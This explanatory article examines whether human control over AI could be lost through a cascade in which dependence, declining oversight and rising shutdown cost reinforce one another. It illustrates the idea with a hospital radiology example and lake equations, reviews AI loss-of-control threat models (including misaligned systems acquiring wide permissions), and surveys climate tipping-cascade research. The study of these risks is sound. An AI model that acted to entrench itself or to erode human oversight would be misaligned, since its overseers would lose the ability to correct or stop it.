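# Tipping cascades in the loss of control over AI: dependence, oversight and shutdown cost

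## What is the claimed cascade, and what is a point of no return?

In a tipping cascade, one system passes a threshold, and the resulting change pushes another system past its own threshold. The idea comes mainly from climate science, where a melting ice sheet can disturb an ocean current. One hypothesis about artificial intelligence (AI) is that people might lose control of AI systems through such a cascade, without any single dramatic event. As people hand more work to AI, they lose some of their ability to check and correct it. Systems that nobody can check properly are hard to replace, so stopping them costs more. People therefore leave them running, build further work on top of them, and come to depend on them more. If each step feeds the next, the point of no return, after which people can no longer take back control, might arrive earlier than any one of the three trends would suggest.

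Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists who each read 50 scans a day, 500 in all. The hospital buys an AI system that drafts the reports, and in the first year the doctors still read every scan before comparing their findings with the draft. The drafts are good, so the doctors begin to check drafts instead of reading scans, and each of them signs off 150 reports a day. The hospital takes on patients from a neighbouring town and books surgery on the assumption that 1,500 scans a day will be reported on time.

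Each doctor now has a third of the old time per scan, and the newest recruits have hardly ever read one unaided. Mistakes surface later, and nobody is sure which kinds the system tends to make. In the fifth year an update makes the system miss one type of small tumour. The managers consider switching it off, but ten out-of-practice doctors might read 400 scans a day, leaving another 1,100 unread each day. Training a new radiologist takes many years. They leave the system on with a warning attached. The following year they buy the same vendor's scheduling software, because it works best with what they already have.

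No manager in this example acts foolishly, but one of them could have stopped the cycle early on by paying the doctors to keep reading some scans without AI.

### Thresholds, with a lake as the example

A shallow lake illustrates most of the terms used here. In a clear lake, water plants hold the mud down and take up nutrients, which keeps the water clear enough for the plants to get light. Fertiliser washing off nearby fields feeds algae, which cloud the water. The cloudiness is a state variable, a quantity that describes a system's current condition. The amount of fertiliser entering the lake is a control parameter, a slowly changing outside pressure on the system.

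For years, as more fertiliser washes into a lake, the water gets only slightly cloudier. Then, at some load, the algae shade out the plants, the mud loosens, the water clouds further and more plants die. The lake becomes turbid even if the farmers add nothing more. That load is the lake's tipping point. In general, a tipping point is the value of a control parameter, here the fertiliser load, at which a system leaves its present state for a different one and the system itself drives further change. A system that has a tipping point is called a tipping element.

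Farmers who cut the load back to 99 will not get their clear lake back, because the plants that kept it clear have gone. They may have to cut it to 40. This is hysteresis, which means that the pressure must fall below the level that caused a change before the change reverses. Between 40 and 100 the lake is bistable, meaning that it has two stable states under the same outside conditions, and which one it is in depends on its history. A storm that stirs up enough mud can turn a clear lake in this range murky with no change in fertiliser. The storm pushes the lake across the basin boundary, the dividing line between starting conditions that lead to one stable state and those that lead to the other.

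In the AI hypothesis, the control parameter is AI capability, which no single hospital sets. The theory is simplest when the control parameter changes slowly compared with the system, but AI has improved faster than hospitals train staff. Nobody expects AI capability to fall, so an organisation that wanted to recover would have to rebuild its own skills and alternatives while that capability stayed high.

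There are three state variables:

- Dependence is how much people would lose, and for how long, if they withdrew AI from work they now do with it.
- Oversight capacity is the ability of people and institutions to check, understand and correct what AI systems do.
- Shutdown cost is the loss that follows from stopping an AI system, including the cost of replacing what it did.

A coupling is an influence of one variable on another, and the coupling strength measures how strong that influence is. A destabilising coupling pushes the second variable towards its tipping point, while a stabilising one, such as a rule that requires extra training whenever error rates rise, pushes it away.

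Dependence and shutdown cost overlap, because the 1,100 unread scans count towards both. If a study found the two rising together, that result would be partly true by definition. The substantive claim, which could be false, is that losing oversight itself raises shutdown cost, so that a hospital that no longer understands what its system does will pay more to replace it than an equally dependent hospital that does.

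### The point of no return

A point of no return is the time after which people could not restore effective control over AI at a cost they could bear, even if they tried. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writing on the subject never says what people would lose. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving goals requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In the hospital, that means noticing the missed tumours, deciding to act, and being able to act. Oversight capacity covers most of this loop, and shutdown cost affects the last step when the action is to stop the system. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough.

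Chin and colleagues also hold that control comes in degrees, and that any statement about control has to specify who has it and at what level. The radiology department may have lost control over how it reads scans while the hospital still treats its patients well, and a health ministry may be in full control of a health system even if several hospitals in it are not in full control themselves. A point of no return for the department therefore need not be one for the hospital or the ministry.

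Let C be the cost of restoring control at a given moment, and B the most that the people concerned could bear. The point of no return is the time after which C always exceeds B. Dependence, oversight capacity and shutdown cost together determine C, along with how quickly each can recover. B depends on how rich the people are and what alternatives they have.

This is why no single measurement can show that a point of no return has been passed. Suppose two hospitals both send 90% of their scans through AI. One pays its doctors to read scans unaided one day a month and has an agreement to borrow staff from the hospital next door, while the other does neither. A survey of AI use would show similar dependence at both, but the first is better prepared to work without AI. If the hospital next door uses the same vendor, though, the agreement won't help on the day the vendor's system fails, and studying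 the first hospital alone would not reveal this. The words "for good" add another difficulty because they concern the future. C might rise above B during a crisis and fall back a year later.

A point of no return is a date, so it also differs from a tipping point, which is a value of the outside pressure. A lake can tip and still be recoverable if the farmers can afford to cut the load to 40. The cost of going back can also rise smoothly past what people can pay, without any tipping point. The cascade hypothesis needs both ideas, plus the claim that the couplings connect them.

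### Where the claim comes from

A short passage on "erosion of control" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, comes closest to stating the whole cascade. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to firms that do, and that once AI-run operations set the pace, keeping up takes more AI. Eventually, by the paper's account, essential infrastructure and markets can't be separated from AI without risking collapse, people have lost the skills to take back command, and the cost of shutting AI down keeps growing. The paper applies the same argument to armed forces, since a military without AI would be outmatched.

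This account includes every part of the cascade, but competition drives it. Dependence leads directly to more dependence, whether or not oversight has declined. If that is right, dependence could tip by itself, and the other parts of the loop would only make the change faster or harder to undo. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which also cannot be shut down without immense cost. The comparison slightly weakens their argument, because rich societies have depended on their grids for generations and engineers still run them. A high shutdown cost does not amount to a loss of control while the people in charge understand the system they cannot switch off, so the argument depends on oversight actually declining.

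In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a threshold but no feedback loop. In their "state of vulnerability", an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once a catalyst occurs. The catalyst is either misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend) or a malfunction. They expect society to reach this state because the rewards for giving AI wider permissions will grow until today's restrictions become too expensive to keep. After that, each change in a system or its use brings another chance of a catalyst.

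The dice argument depends on the odds staying constant. If each change carried a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster after 100 changes would be about 63%. If safety work halved the risk with each change, the total would stay below 2%. Stix and colleagues think that enough layers of defence may, at least in theory, keep the danger in check. Their state of vulnerability is therefore not a point of no return, because people in it can still act. They do not estimate the risk or say when society will enter that state.

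The main source on couplings between systems is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It covers a society's economy, culture and state, each of which serves people partly because it needs their work. They argue that as AI replaces that work, a failure in one system spreads to the others, and that attempts at repair can spread it too. Their best example is redistribution. If AI takes most wages, the state can tax AI profits and pay its citizens an income. But a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and the citizens now depend on it for money. Repairing the economy has therefore weakened people's influence over the state. In the terms used for the lake, redistribution looks like a stabilising link but is a destabilising one.

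They also give a reason to distrust single indicators. In the milder version of their scenario, the economy grows and people are richer in absolute terms, but the share of decisions they influence shrinks, so someone tracking only output would see an improvement and miss the loss of influence.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system takes over abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms wear down society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse it cannot recover from. In the paper's illustrative scenario, set in 2040, the trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Markets already destabilized by AI then crash, unrest follows among people who distrust each other after years of disinformation, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Like the storm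 on the lake, the cyberattack does its damage because the system was already near the boundary.

None of these four works fits a coupled model to data. Hendrycks and colleagues argue entirely in prose. Kulveit and colleagues plot one simplified simulation, in which wages rise and then collapse as automation nears completion, but it covers only labour and illustrates a possible path. They list where tipping points lie as a question for future research. Kasirzadeh likewise leaves threshold values and the mathematics of abrupt transitions to later work, along with building and validating dynamic models. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, includes gradual loss of control among six dangers to be mapped step by step from hazard to harm, but also does not aim to quantify the risk.

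The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios count only the feedback that makes things worse. He says that his two cases, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group, both picture a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people usually notice, organise and push back. This overstates what the two texts claim. Kulveit's group discuss the hope that states, markets and culture will restrain one another and give reasons to doubt it, and Kasirzadeh describes a capacity for self-correction that fails under accumulated strain. The objection is still partly right, because neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit's group says how strong the corrective forces are, so a reader cannot tell whether they would hold. Jedlička does not measure them either, and he says his historical analogies are mainly heuristic.

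### Two open questions

Destabilising links between dependence, oversight capacity and shutdown cost should bring the point of no return forward, by an amount that depends on the strength of the links and how fast each variable responds. A weak link might bring it forward by a few weeks, too little to change what anyone would do. A strong one could create a tipping point in the combined system even if none of the three variables had one on its own. Stabilising links have the opposite effect, and they may strengthen as people become alarmed.

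Data may not show whether the coupling exists. Suppose a survey followed a thousand hospitals for five years and found dependence and shutdown cost rising while oversight capacity fell. The hypothesis predicts that pattern, but it could also arise with no influence running between the three. Better AI might lead hospitals to use more of it, make the systems harder to follow, and make them more valuable and so more costly to stop. AI capability would then be a common driver, an outside factor that moves variables together so that they look linked when neither affects the other. A coupling is identifiable if data of the kind available can determine its strength, rather than fitting different strengths equally well. Whether the coupling is real matters to the managers of the invented hospital. If it is, paying doctors to read scans unaided would keep up their skills and also hold down the cost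 of switching the system off later. If capability drives everything, the same spending would improve the doctors' skills but leave the cost of switching off unchanged.

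## How does a link between two systems move a tipping point?

Suppose a stream runs from one shallow lake into another. If the upstream lake turns murky, its algae and nutrients wash into the downstream lake, which then needs less fertiliser from surrounding farms to turn murky too. In *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, Klose, Karle and colleagues (2020) used two short equations to calculate how much less. Climate scientists use almost the same equations for ice sheets and ocean currents.

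### One lake

A single lake follows the equation

dx/dt = a·x − b·x³ + c

where x is the cloudiness of the water and dx/dt is the speed at which it changes. Negative values of x mean clear water and positive values mean murky water. The control parameter c is the fertiliser load, with zero at a middling load, so a negative c simply means a light one. The term a·x pushes a lake further the way it already leans, since plants keep clear water clear and algae keep murky water murky. The term −b·x³ stops that push from growing without limit. Both a and b are positive constants.

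With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the water stops changing when x is −1, 0 or 1. If a storm stirs a clear lake from −1 to −0.9, the equation gives a speed of −0.171, so the water clears again. A murky lake at 1 also returns to 1 after a small disturbance. Any small disturbance from 0 grows, so 0 is the basin boundary between clear and murky.

As the farmers slowly add fertiliser, the clear state drifts up from −1 and the boundary drifts down from 0 to meet it. The pull back towards clear water, x − x³, is strongest at x = −1/√3, or about −0.577, where it equals −0.385. Once c goes above 0.385, no pull on the clear side is strong enough to balance it, and the lake slides to a murky state at about 1.155. For other values of a and b the threshold is

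c = 2·√((a/3)³/b)

Klose and colleagues call this the intrinsic tipping point, the threshold of a system with no neighbours. The equation is symmetrical, so the farmers must bring c down to −0.385 before the water clears. The lake that turned murky at a load of 100 and cleared at 40 fits this equation if c = 0 is a load of 70 and each 0.1 of c equals about 7.8 units of fertiliser.

### Adding the stream

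For the downstream lake, Klose and colleagues add one term:

dx₂/dt = x₂ − x₂³ + c₂ + d·x₁

Here x₁ is the cloudiness of the upstream lake and d is the coupling strength. The upstream lake keeps its old equation because the stream flows only one way. Since d·x₁ sits beside c₂ in the equation, water from upstream has the same effect as a change in the downstream farmers' own load. The downstream lake tips when the sum c₂ + d·x₁ passes 0.385, that is, when

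c₂ > 0.385 − d·x₁

The right-hand side is the effective tipping point.

If d = 0.2, an upstream lake that has tipped (x₁ is about 1.155) lowers the downstream threshold to 0.385 − 0.231 = 0.154, which is a load of 82 instead of 100. This is facilitated tipping. An upstream lake resting at x₁ = −1 raises the threshold to 0.385 + 0.2 = 0.585, a load of about 116. This is impeded tipping, which happens in the example because clean water from upstream dilutes the fertiliser.

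The upstream lake protects its neighbour for longer than it should, right up to the point of tipping. Just before it tips, x₁ has climbed to −0.577, and the downstream threshold is still 0.500. Klose and colleagues point out the same oddity in their climate example, where a Greenland ice sheet that has started to melt still steadies the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. They suggest that a different coupling function could remove this effect.

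A clean upstream lake can also make a murky downstream lake clear again, which is called back-tipping. With x₁ = −1 and d = 0.2, the downstream lake clears when c₂ falls below −0.185, a load of about 56 rather than 40. If d is above 0.385, it clears even at c₂ = 0. With a murky lake upstream at x₁ = 1, c₂ would have to fall below −0.585, a load of about 24. Farmers who want both lakes clear should therefore start with the upstream lake.

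The same arithmetic applies to a chain of lakes. Klose and colleagues push the first of three lakes just past its threshold, to c = 0.4, and hold the other two at 0.2, with d = 0.2 for both streams. All three turn murky, although in fertiliser terms the first lake receives a load of 101 and the other two only 86 each.

A stabilising link has a negative d. With d = −0.2, a tipped upstream system raises the downstream threshold to 0.616, and an untipped one lowers it to 0.185.

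### What does an untipped neighbour do?

The term d·x₁ assumes that a healthy neighbour actively helps. Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, instead use ½·d·(x₁ + 1) in their general equation, which is zero while the neighbour rests at −1. They add the 1 so that the direction of the influence depends only on the sign of d and not on the neighbour's state. With a positive d, a neighbour can then push a system towards its threshold but cannot hold it back.

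The simulations use d·s/10 in place of ½·d, where s is the strength of each link, taken from a survey of experts. For the link from Greenland to the Atlantic circulation, s can be as high as 10, which makes the term d·(x₁ + 1).

Now let two identical lakes exchange water through a channel, with d = 0.2 in both directions and the same load on each. Lakes that start out alike stay alike, so one x describes both. With the d·x form, each lake follows

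dx/dt = x − x³ + c + 0.2·x = 1.2·x − x³ + c

This is the one-lake equation with a = 1.2, so the threshold is 2·√(0.4³) = 0.506. Using d·(x + 1) adds a constant of 0.2, which acts like fertiliser and lowers the threshold to 0.506 − 0.2 = 0.306. So although the link is supposed to destabilise both lakes, the first version raises their joint threshold by almost a third, while the second lowers it by a fifth.

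The table gives the value of c at which a lake tips for each way of writing the link, always with d = 0.2. Without a link, the lake tips at c = 0.385.

| Situation | d·x | d·(x + 1) | ½·d·(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream lake clear (x₁ = −1) | 0.585 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Upstream lake about to tip (x₁ = −0.577) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.343 |
| Upstream lake murky (x₁ = 1.155) | 0.154 | −0.046 | 0.169 |
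| Two identical lakes, linked both ways | 0.506 | 0.306 | 0.344 |

The negative number means that the downstream lake tips even at c₂ = 0.

Both forms are valid, since they differ only by the constant d, which could be folded into c. In the d·x form, 0.385 is the threshold of a lake with no neighbour, while in the d·(x + 1) form it is the threshold of a lake whose neighbour is healthy. A downstream threshold measured while clean water is flowing in already includes the neighbour's protection, so the d·x form would count that protection twice. The same probably applies to any threshold researchers could estimate for AI, since they would mostly be observing organisations that started with little dependence.

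The choice can even determine whether a cascade happens. Klose and colleagues study a pair of systems with links of opposite sign, modelled on the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic circulation. Meltwater weakens the circulation, and a weaker circulation brings less heat north, which protects the ice. They set d to 0.2 in one direction and −0.2 in the other and find that both systems can tip before either reaches its own threshold. If the pressure on both rises together, the ice sheet tips at about 0.19 and causes the circulation to tip too. They conclude that a cascade is more likely when one of the two links is negative.

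That conclusion depends on the d·x form, in which today's strong circulation counts as extra pressure on the ice. With d·(x + 1) and the same strengths, the circulation tips alone at about 0.35, and the resulting cooling keeps the ice sheet from tipping until the pressure reaches about 0.85. The second calculation seems the better guide because Greenland's present threshold already reflects the heat that the circulation brings.

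Readers cannot always tell the forms apart by looking. Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks*, write the link as d·x, but their untipped state is 0 and their tipped state is 1. Their link is therefore zero at the start, and converting their units gives exactly d·(x + 1). They calculate that an element under no outside pressure tips when d exceeds its threshold divided by the distance its neighbour moves. They print a threshold of 0.183, though their own parameters give 0.192. Setting d = 0.2 produces a cascade in their model but not in the 2020 equation of Klose and colleagues, because the downstream threshold in that equation is 0.154 and the pressure is zero.

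Whichever form one uses, linking two identical systems both ways adds d to a, so a strong enough link can create a tipping point that neither system had alone. If a is negative, a single system has no threshold, and x rises smoothly with c. But two such systems with a = −0.1 and b = 1, linked both ways with d = 0.3, together behave like one system with a = 0.2, which is bistable over a narrow range of c about 0.07 wide.

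### How close was the downstream system already?

What happens after the upstream system tips depends on the downstream pressure c₂ as well as the coupling strength. In *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?*, Klose, Wunderling and colleagues (2021) hold c₂ fixed, slowly raise the upstream pressure c₁, and get three patterns depending on c₂. They use the ½·d·(x₁ + 1) form of the coupling. The values below are for d = 0.2.

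If c₂ is 0.16, the downstream lake does not tip when its neighbour does, because its threshold has fallen only to 0.169. But a murky lake gets slightly murkier as its load grows, so if the upstream farmers keep adding fertiliser, the downstream lake tips when c₁ reaches about 0.70. This is a two-phase cascade. The farmers can prevent the second tipping by holding c₁ between 0.385 and 0.70.

If c₂ is 0.25, the downstream lake crosses its threshold when x₁ is about 0.35, while the upstream lake is still tipping. This is a domino cascade, and freezing the upstream load at that moment would not stop it. If c₂ is 0.34, the downstream lake crosses its threshold at x₁ = −0.55, when the upstream lake has barely left its clear state at −0.577. The two lakes then tip almost together in a joint cascade, and an observer could not easily tell which tipped first.

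The stream and the upstream lake are the same in all three cases. So in the hospital example, evidence of a strong link from dependence to oversight would not be enough to predict a cascade. We would also need to know how much slack the department's oversight had at the start.

### Fast and slow systems

The threshold formulas leave out how long tipping takes, which varies greatly between real systems. Wunderling and colleagues assume 50 years for the Amazon rainforest and 4,900 for the Greenland ice sheet at 4 °C of warming. Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2026), in *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*, study how such differences matter when one system influences another. They call a cascade accelerating if the downstream system responds much faster than the upstream one, and decelerating if it responds much more slowly.

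Ritchie and colleagues use the one-lake equation with a = 3 and b = 1, which puts the threshold at 2, and slowly raise the upstream pressure from 0 to 4. Their link is b·(x − X₋), where b is now the coupling strength and X₋ is the upstream system's starting state, so the link is zero at the start. The upstream system moves from −1.73 to 2.20, a change of 3.93, so the link grows to 3.93b. The downstream system can therefore reach its threshold only if b is more than 2/3.93, which agrees with the minimum of about 0.51 that they report.

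With this lasting kind of link, the downstream system's speed affects when it finishes tipping, but not whether it tips. For b between 0.51 and about 0.54, the downstream system starts to tip only after the upstream one has settled. For larger b, it starts while the upstream system is still tipping. A fast downstream system then finishes before the upstream one, while a slow one may finish centuries after it.

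Above roughly 2.7, the downstream system crosses its threshold before the upstream one does, because the small early drift upstream is enough to push it over. If the downstream system is also fast, it finishes tipping before the upstream system starts. Ritchie and colleagues warn that this order could make it look as if the downstream system caused the upstream one to tip, when in their equations the downstream system has no influence on the upstream one.

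Speed matters more when the link is temporary. Meltwater from Greenland depends on how fast the ice is shrinking, so it rises while the ice sheet is tipping and falls afterwards. Ritchie and colleagues represent such a link with a bell-shaped function that peaks midway through the upstream tipping. If the peak stays below the downstream threshold, the downstream system does not tip. If the peak exceeds the threshold, a fast system tips during the brief crossing, while a slow one may hardly move before the pressure falls, and it then returns to its old state. They draw on an earlier result that the safe height of an overshoot shrinks with the square of its duration, so pressure that stays above the threshold for twice as long can exceed it by only a quarter as much.

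Both kinds of link could exist in a hospital. While a radiology department is installing an AI system, training sessions and software faults leave the doctors less time to check its reports for a few months. The doctors also go without practice at reading scans for as long as the AI does the reading. If checking skills take years to fade, they would probably survive the installation but not the loss of practice.

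A slow downstream system also leaves time to act after it crosses its threshold. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that relatively quick action could still rescue a system, such as a coral reef, that has in effect already tipped and is moving to a new state. In the lake equations, this works if the farmers cut the load before the water crosses the basin boundary for the lower load.

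### What the equations leave out

Real lakes have storms, which the equations leave out. Hastings and colleagues picture a system as a ball in a landscape of valleys. Slowly raising the pressure flattens the valley until the ball rolls out, but random knocks can throw the ball over the hill earlier, and this becomes more likely as the system nears its threshold. In the one-lake equation, the hill between clear and murky is 0.25 high at c = 0, 0.082 at c = 0.2 and 0.025 at c = 0.3. A link that adds 0.1 of pressure to a lake at 0.2 therefore removes more than two thirds of the remaining hill. The lake is still below its threshold of 0.385, but a much smaller storm can now turn it murky.

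The equations also cannot produce tipping caused by the speed of change alone. Hastings and colleagues describe how many ecosystems cope with a slow change but collapse under a fast one of the same size, because conditions change faster than the system can adjust. In the lake equation, the clear state always lies below −0.577 and the basin boundary always lies above that value. A clear lake whose load stays under the threshold therefore settles into the new clear state, however suddenly c jumps. This is a serious gap for the AI hypothesis, because a hospital that could adapt to a new capability over ten years might not manage it in two.

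The link may not be linear. With d·x₁, each equal step in the upstream system has the same effect on the downstream one. But oversight in a department might hold up well until the last doctor who learned to read scans without AI retires. The threshold formula still works in such a case if d·x₁ is replaced with the function that describes the link, though that function is harder to estimate than a single number.

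Klose and colleagues justify the cubic equation by a mathematical result under which a whole class of systems shares its pattern of stable states and thresholds. But distances to a threshold in the equation need not match those in a real system. The shift in the threshold from 0.385 to 0.154 is a 60% cut in c, but an 18% cut in the farmers' fertiliser load, from 100 to 82. Far from the threshold, a real lake need not follow a cubic at all. Klose and colleagues describe what their model shows as "hypothetical, but mathematically possible".

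Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* that coupling between systems can bring tipping forward or delay it, depending on whether destabilising or stabilising links dominate. A forecast needs the thresholds and the strength and sign of each link. They add that even in climate research these values come largely from expert judgement, and that methods for estimating them from observed or simulated cascades are still at an early stage.

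## What has climate research found about tipping cascades?

Climate scientists study tipping cascades mainly with models, because they can't melt an ice sheet as an experiment to see how the ocean responds. The strengths of the links in those models come largely from one questionnaire, which 52 experts answered between October 2005 and April 2006 (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009, *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*).

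### Asking the experts

The questionnaire covered the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest, El Niño (a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific) and the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. Each expert picked the systems they knew about and gave a lowest and a highest probability that a given amount of warming by 2200 would trigger a change in each one. Kriegler and colleagues defined each change by its end state, such as a largely ice-free Greenland, or an Amazon in which at least half the forest has become savannah, grassland or seasonal forest. They counted a change as triggered if it had started or become inevitable, since an ice sheet can take far longer than 200 years to melt. The experts also judged how the tipping of one system would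 change the probability that another would tip.

Their answers varied widely. Nine of the 52 declined to give any probabilities. A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. People who rated themselves most expert on a system were no surer, with 38% of their ranges that wide. Experts disagreed most notably about West Antarctica, and *The odds of tipping*, a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), suggests that some estimates may have been higher because some glaciers had recently sped up. Almost everyone agreed that more warming meant more risk. Using cautious lower bounds, Kriegler and colleagues put the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes at 0.16 for 2 to 4 °C of warming above the level of 2000, and at 0.56 for more than 4 °C.

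The method included some protection against bias. Lam and Majszak (2022) explain in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment* that the experts saw everyone's answers without names and could revise their own, but nobody pressed them to agree. To discourage overconfidence, the questionnaire asked them to imagine a colleague 20 years in the future judging their work. Other biases are harder to remove. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about tipping points may have been more likely to volunteer, and that asking about an event can make it seem more probable. Lam and Majszak add that experts form their views partly by running models, and modellers then use those views to build more models, which can make everyone too confident.

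The answers about links were factors by which one element's tipping changes the likelihood that another tips. If Greenland has tipped, for example, the Atlantic circulation becomes between 1 and 10 times as likely to tip. The table gives the largest factor for each link, as Wunderling and colleagues used it in their 2021 study.

| Link | Effect on the second system | Largest factor | Main process |
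|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland → Atlantic circulation | destabilising | 10 | meltwater dilutes the salty northern ocean |
| Atlantic circulation → Greenland | stabilising | 10 (less likely) | less heat reaches the north |
| Greenland → West Antarctica | destabilising | 10 | sea level rises |
| West Antarctica → Greenland | destabilising | 2 | sea level rises |
| Atlantic circulation → West Antarctica | destabilising | 1.5 | heat builds up in the Southern Ocean |
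| West Antarctica → Atlantic circulation | unclear | 3 either way | meltwater has opposing effects |
| Atlantic circulation → Amazon | unclear | 2 to 4 either way | rainfall patterns shift |

The last row is unclear because a collapse of the circulation would probably move the tropical rain belt south. In one climate model, many parts of the Amazon then dry out while others get more rain, and rainfall decreases in the wet season but increases in the dry season.

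### What 3.7 million simulations found

Wunderling and colleagues linked four of the systems, using the lake equation with global warming in place of fertiliser. They tested El Niño separately because the equation describes it poorly. They took a range of possible thresholds for each system from earlier literature, measured as warming above pre-industrial levels: 0.8 to 3.2 °C for Greenland, 0.8 to 5.5 °C for West Antarctica, 3.5 to 6.0 °C for the Atlantic circulation and 3.5 to 4.5 °C for the Amazon.

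Since the exact thresholds within these ranges and the exact strengths of the links are unknown, they drew 100 random sets of values. They combined each set with nine versions of the network, because each of the two unclear links could be destabilising, stabilising or absent. They ran all 900 combinations at 81 levels of warming, from 0 to 8 °C, and 51 values of the overall coupling strength d, from 0 to 1, for a total of about 3.7 million runs. Each run lasted at least 98,000 simulated years so that even the ice sheets could settle. They counted a cascade when an extra 0.1 °C of warming tipped two or more elements.

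The next table shows how often this happened with warming of up to 2 °C. Each row includes only the runs in which d was no higher than the value on the left.

| Highest d included | One element tips | Two tip | Three tip | Four tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22% | 21% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 15% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

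At least one element tips in about 61% of the runs in every row. That figure follows almost entirely from the assumed thresholds. Half of Greenland's threshold range and about a quarter of West Antarctica's lie below 2 °C. If the two thresholds are drawn independently, at least one falls below 2 °C about 63% of the time. The 61% is therefore a share of the assumptions that Wunderling and colleagues sampled, not the probability that 2 °C of warming will tip something.

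How often cascades occur depends on the strength of the links, d. They occur in 39% of runs if d can be as high as 1, but in only 5% if it stays below 0.1. No measurement shows which range is closer to the truth. Wunderling and colleagues say their model is meant to generate hypotheses, not predictions.

Most cascades began between 1 and 3 °C. They were rarer above 3 °C, because most elements had already passed their own thresholds and would tip without influence from the others. Greenland started up to 65% of cascades, West Antarctica 23% and the Atlantic circulation 13%. The circulation mostly passed cascades on, because it has links to all the other elements. The Amazon could only come last, because the model has no links from it to other elements. These roles also partly reflect the study's assumptions. Wunderling and colleagues counted the element whose threshold was closest to the simulated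 warming as the starter, and they assumed the lowest thresholds for the ice sheets. When they added El Niño and ran 11 million more simulations, the ice sheets still started most cascades, although Greenland's share fell to 40%.

At d = 1, the links lowered the average threshold by about 1.2 °C for West Antarctica, 2.75 °C for the Atlantic circulation and 0.5 °C for the Amazon. For the first two, most of the drop had happened by d = 0.2. The midpoints of the assumed ranges suggest why. The Atlantic circulation's midpoint is 4.75 °C, and lowering it by 2.75 °C gives 2.0 °C, the midpoint for Greenland. Once the link is strong enough for Greenland to tip the circulation, strengthening it further cannot lower the circulation's threshold much, because Greenland still has to tip first.

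If dependence, oversight and shutdown cost were linked in this way, a moderate link could do nearly as much damage as a strong one. The earliest threshold in the network would matter more than the exact strength of the links.

### When a link prevents tipping

Greenland was the exception in these simulations. Its threshold tended to rise as the links grew stronger, because its meltwater weakens the Atlantic circulation and a weaker circulation cools Greenland. An earlier study with a simpler model, in which each element was either on or off, had suggested this loop might stabilize the whole climate system. Wunderling and colleagues found that the loop protected Greenland but the network as a whole became less stable.

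Wunderling, von der Heydt and colleagues (2024), in *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades*, reviewed the wider evidence from simulations, observations and reconstructions of past climates. They judged many of the links between tipping elements to be destabilising, with large uncertainties. The clearest exceptions involve the Atlantic circulation, whose weakening would help to preserve Arctic sea ice. They concluded that scientists cannot rule out cascades over centuries to millennia at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming, or over shorter periods above 2 °C, when the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon might be involved.

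The link from West Antarctica to the Atlantic circulation shows how hard it can be to tell whether the tipping of one system makes the tipping of another more or less likely. Sinet, von der Heydt and Dijkstra (2025), in *Meltwater from West Antarctic ice sheet tipping affects AMOC resilience*, added meltwater to a climate model of medium complexity. When they simulated Greenland melting over 3,500 years, the circulation weakened for about 1,100 years and then collapsed. When they simulated only West Antarctica melting, over 700 years, the circulation weakened but did not collapse. Since both kinds of meltwater weaken the circulation, one would expect the two together to be worse.

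The Atlantic overturning circulation collapsed in some runs. But when West Antarctica began melting 200 years after Greenland and finished within 700 years, the circulation lost at most 60% of its strength and then recovered. Preventing collapse required West Antarctica to melt within about 1,100 years and its meltwater to peak roughly 1,000 years before Greenland's. With other timings, West Antarctic meltwater brought the collapse forward, delayed it, or changed how soon the circulation recovered. When Sinet and colleagues melted Greenland in 1,000 years instead of 3,500, West Antarctic meltwater could at most delay the collapse slightly.

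A single number for coupling strength cannot describe this link, because its effect depends on when and how fast each ice sheet melts. Sinet and colleagues also fixed the melting in advance, so the circulation could not affect the ice sheets. Their runs show that one system's collapse can prevent another's, but not how often this would happen if the ice sheets and the circulation affected each other.

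### Probabilities in place of pushes

The expert factors and the lake equation do not fit together well. An expert who says that Greenland's tipping makes the Atlantic circulation ten times as likely to tip is multiplying a probability, so a 3% chance of tipping at some level of warming would become 30%. Wunderling and colleagues turned that factor into a push on the state of the circulation, added to the pressure from warming. In the lake equation, the same maximum link with d = 0.2 puts the downstream threshold below zero, so the circulation would always tip.

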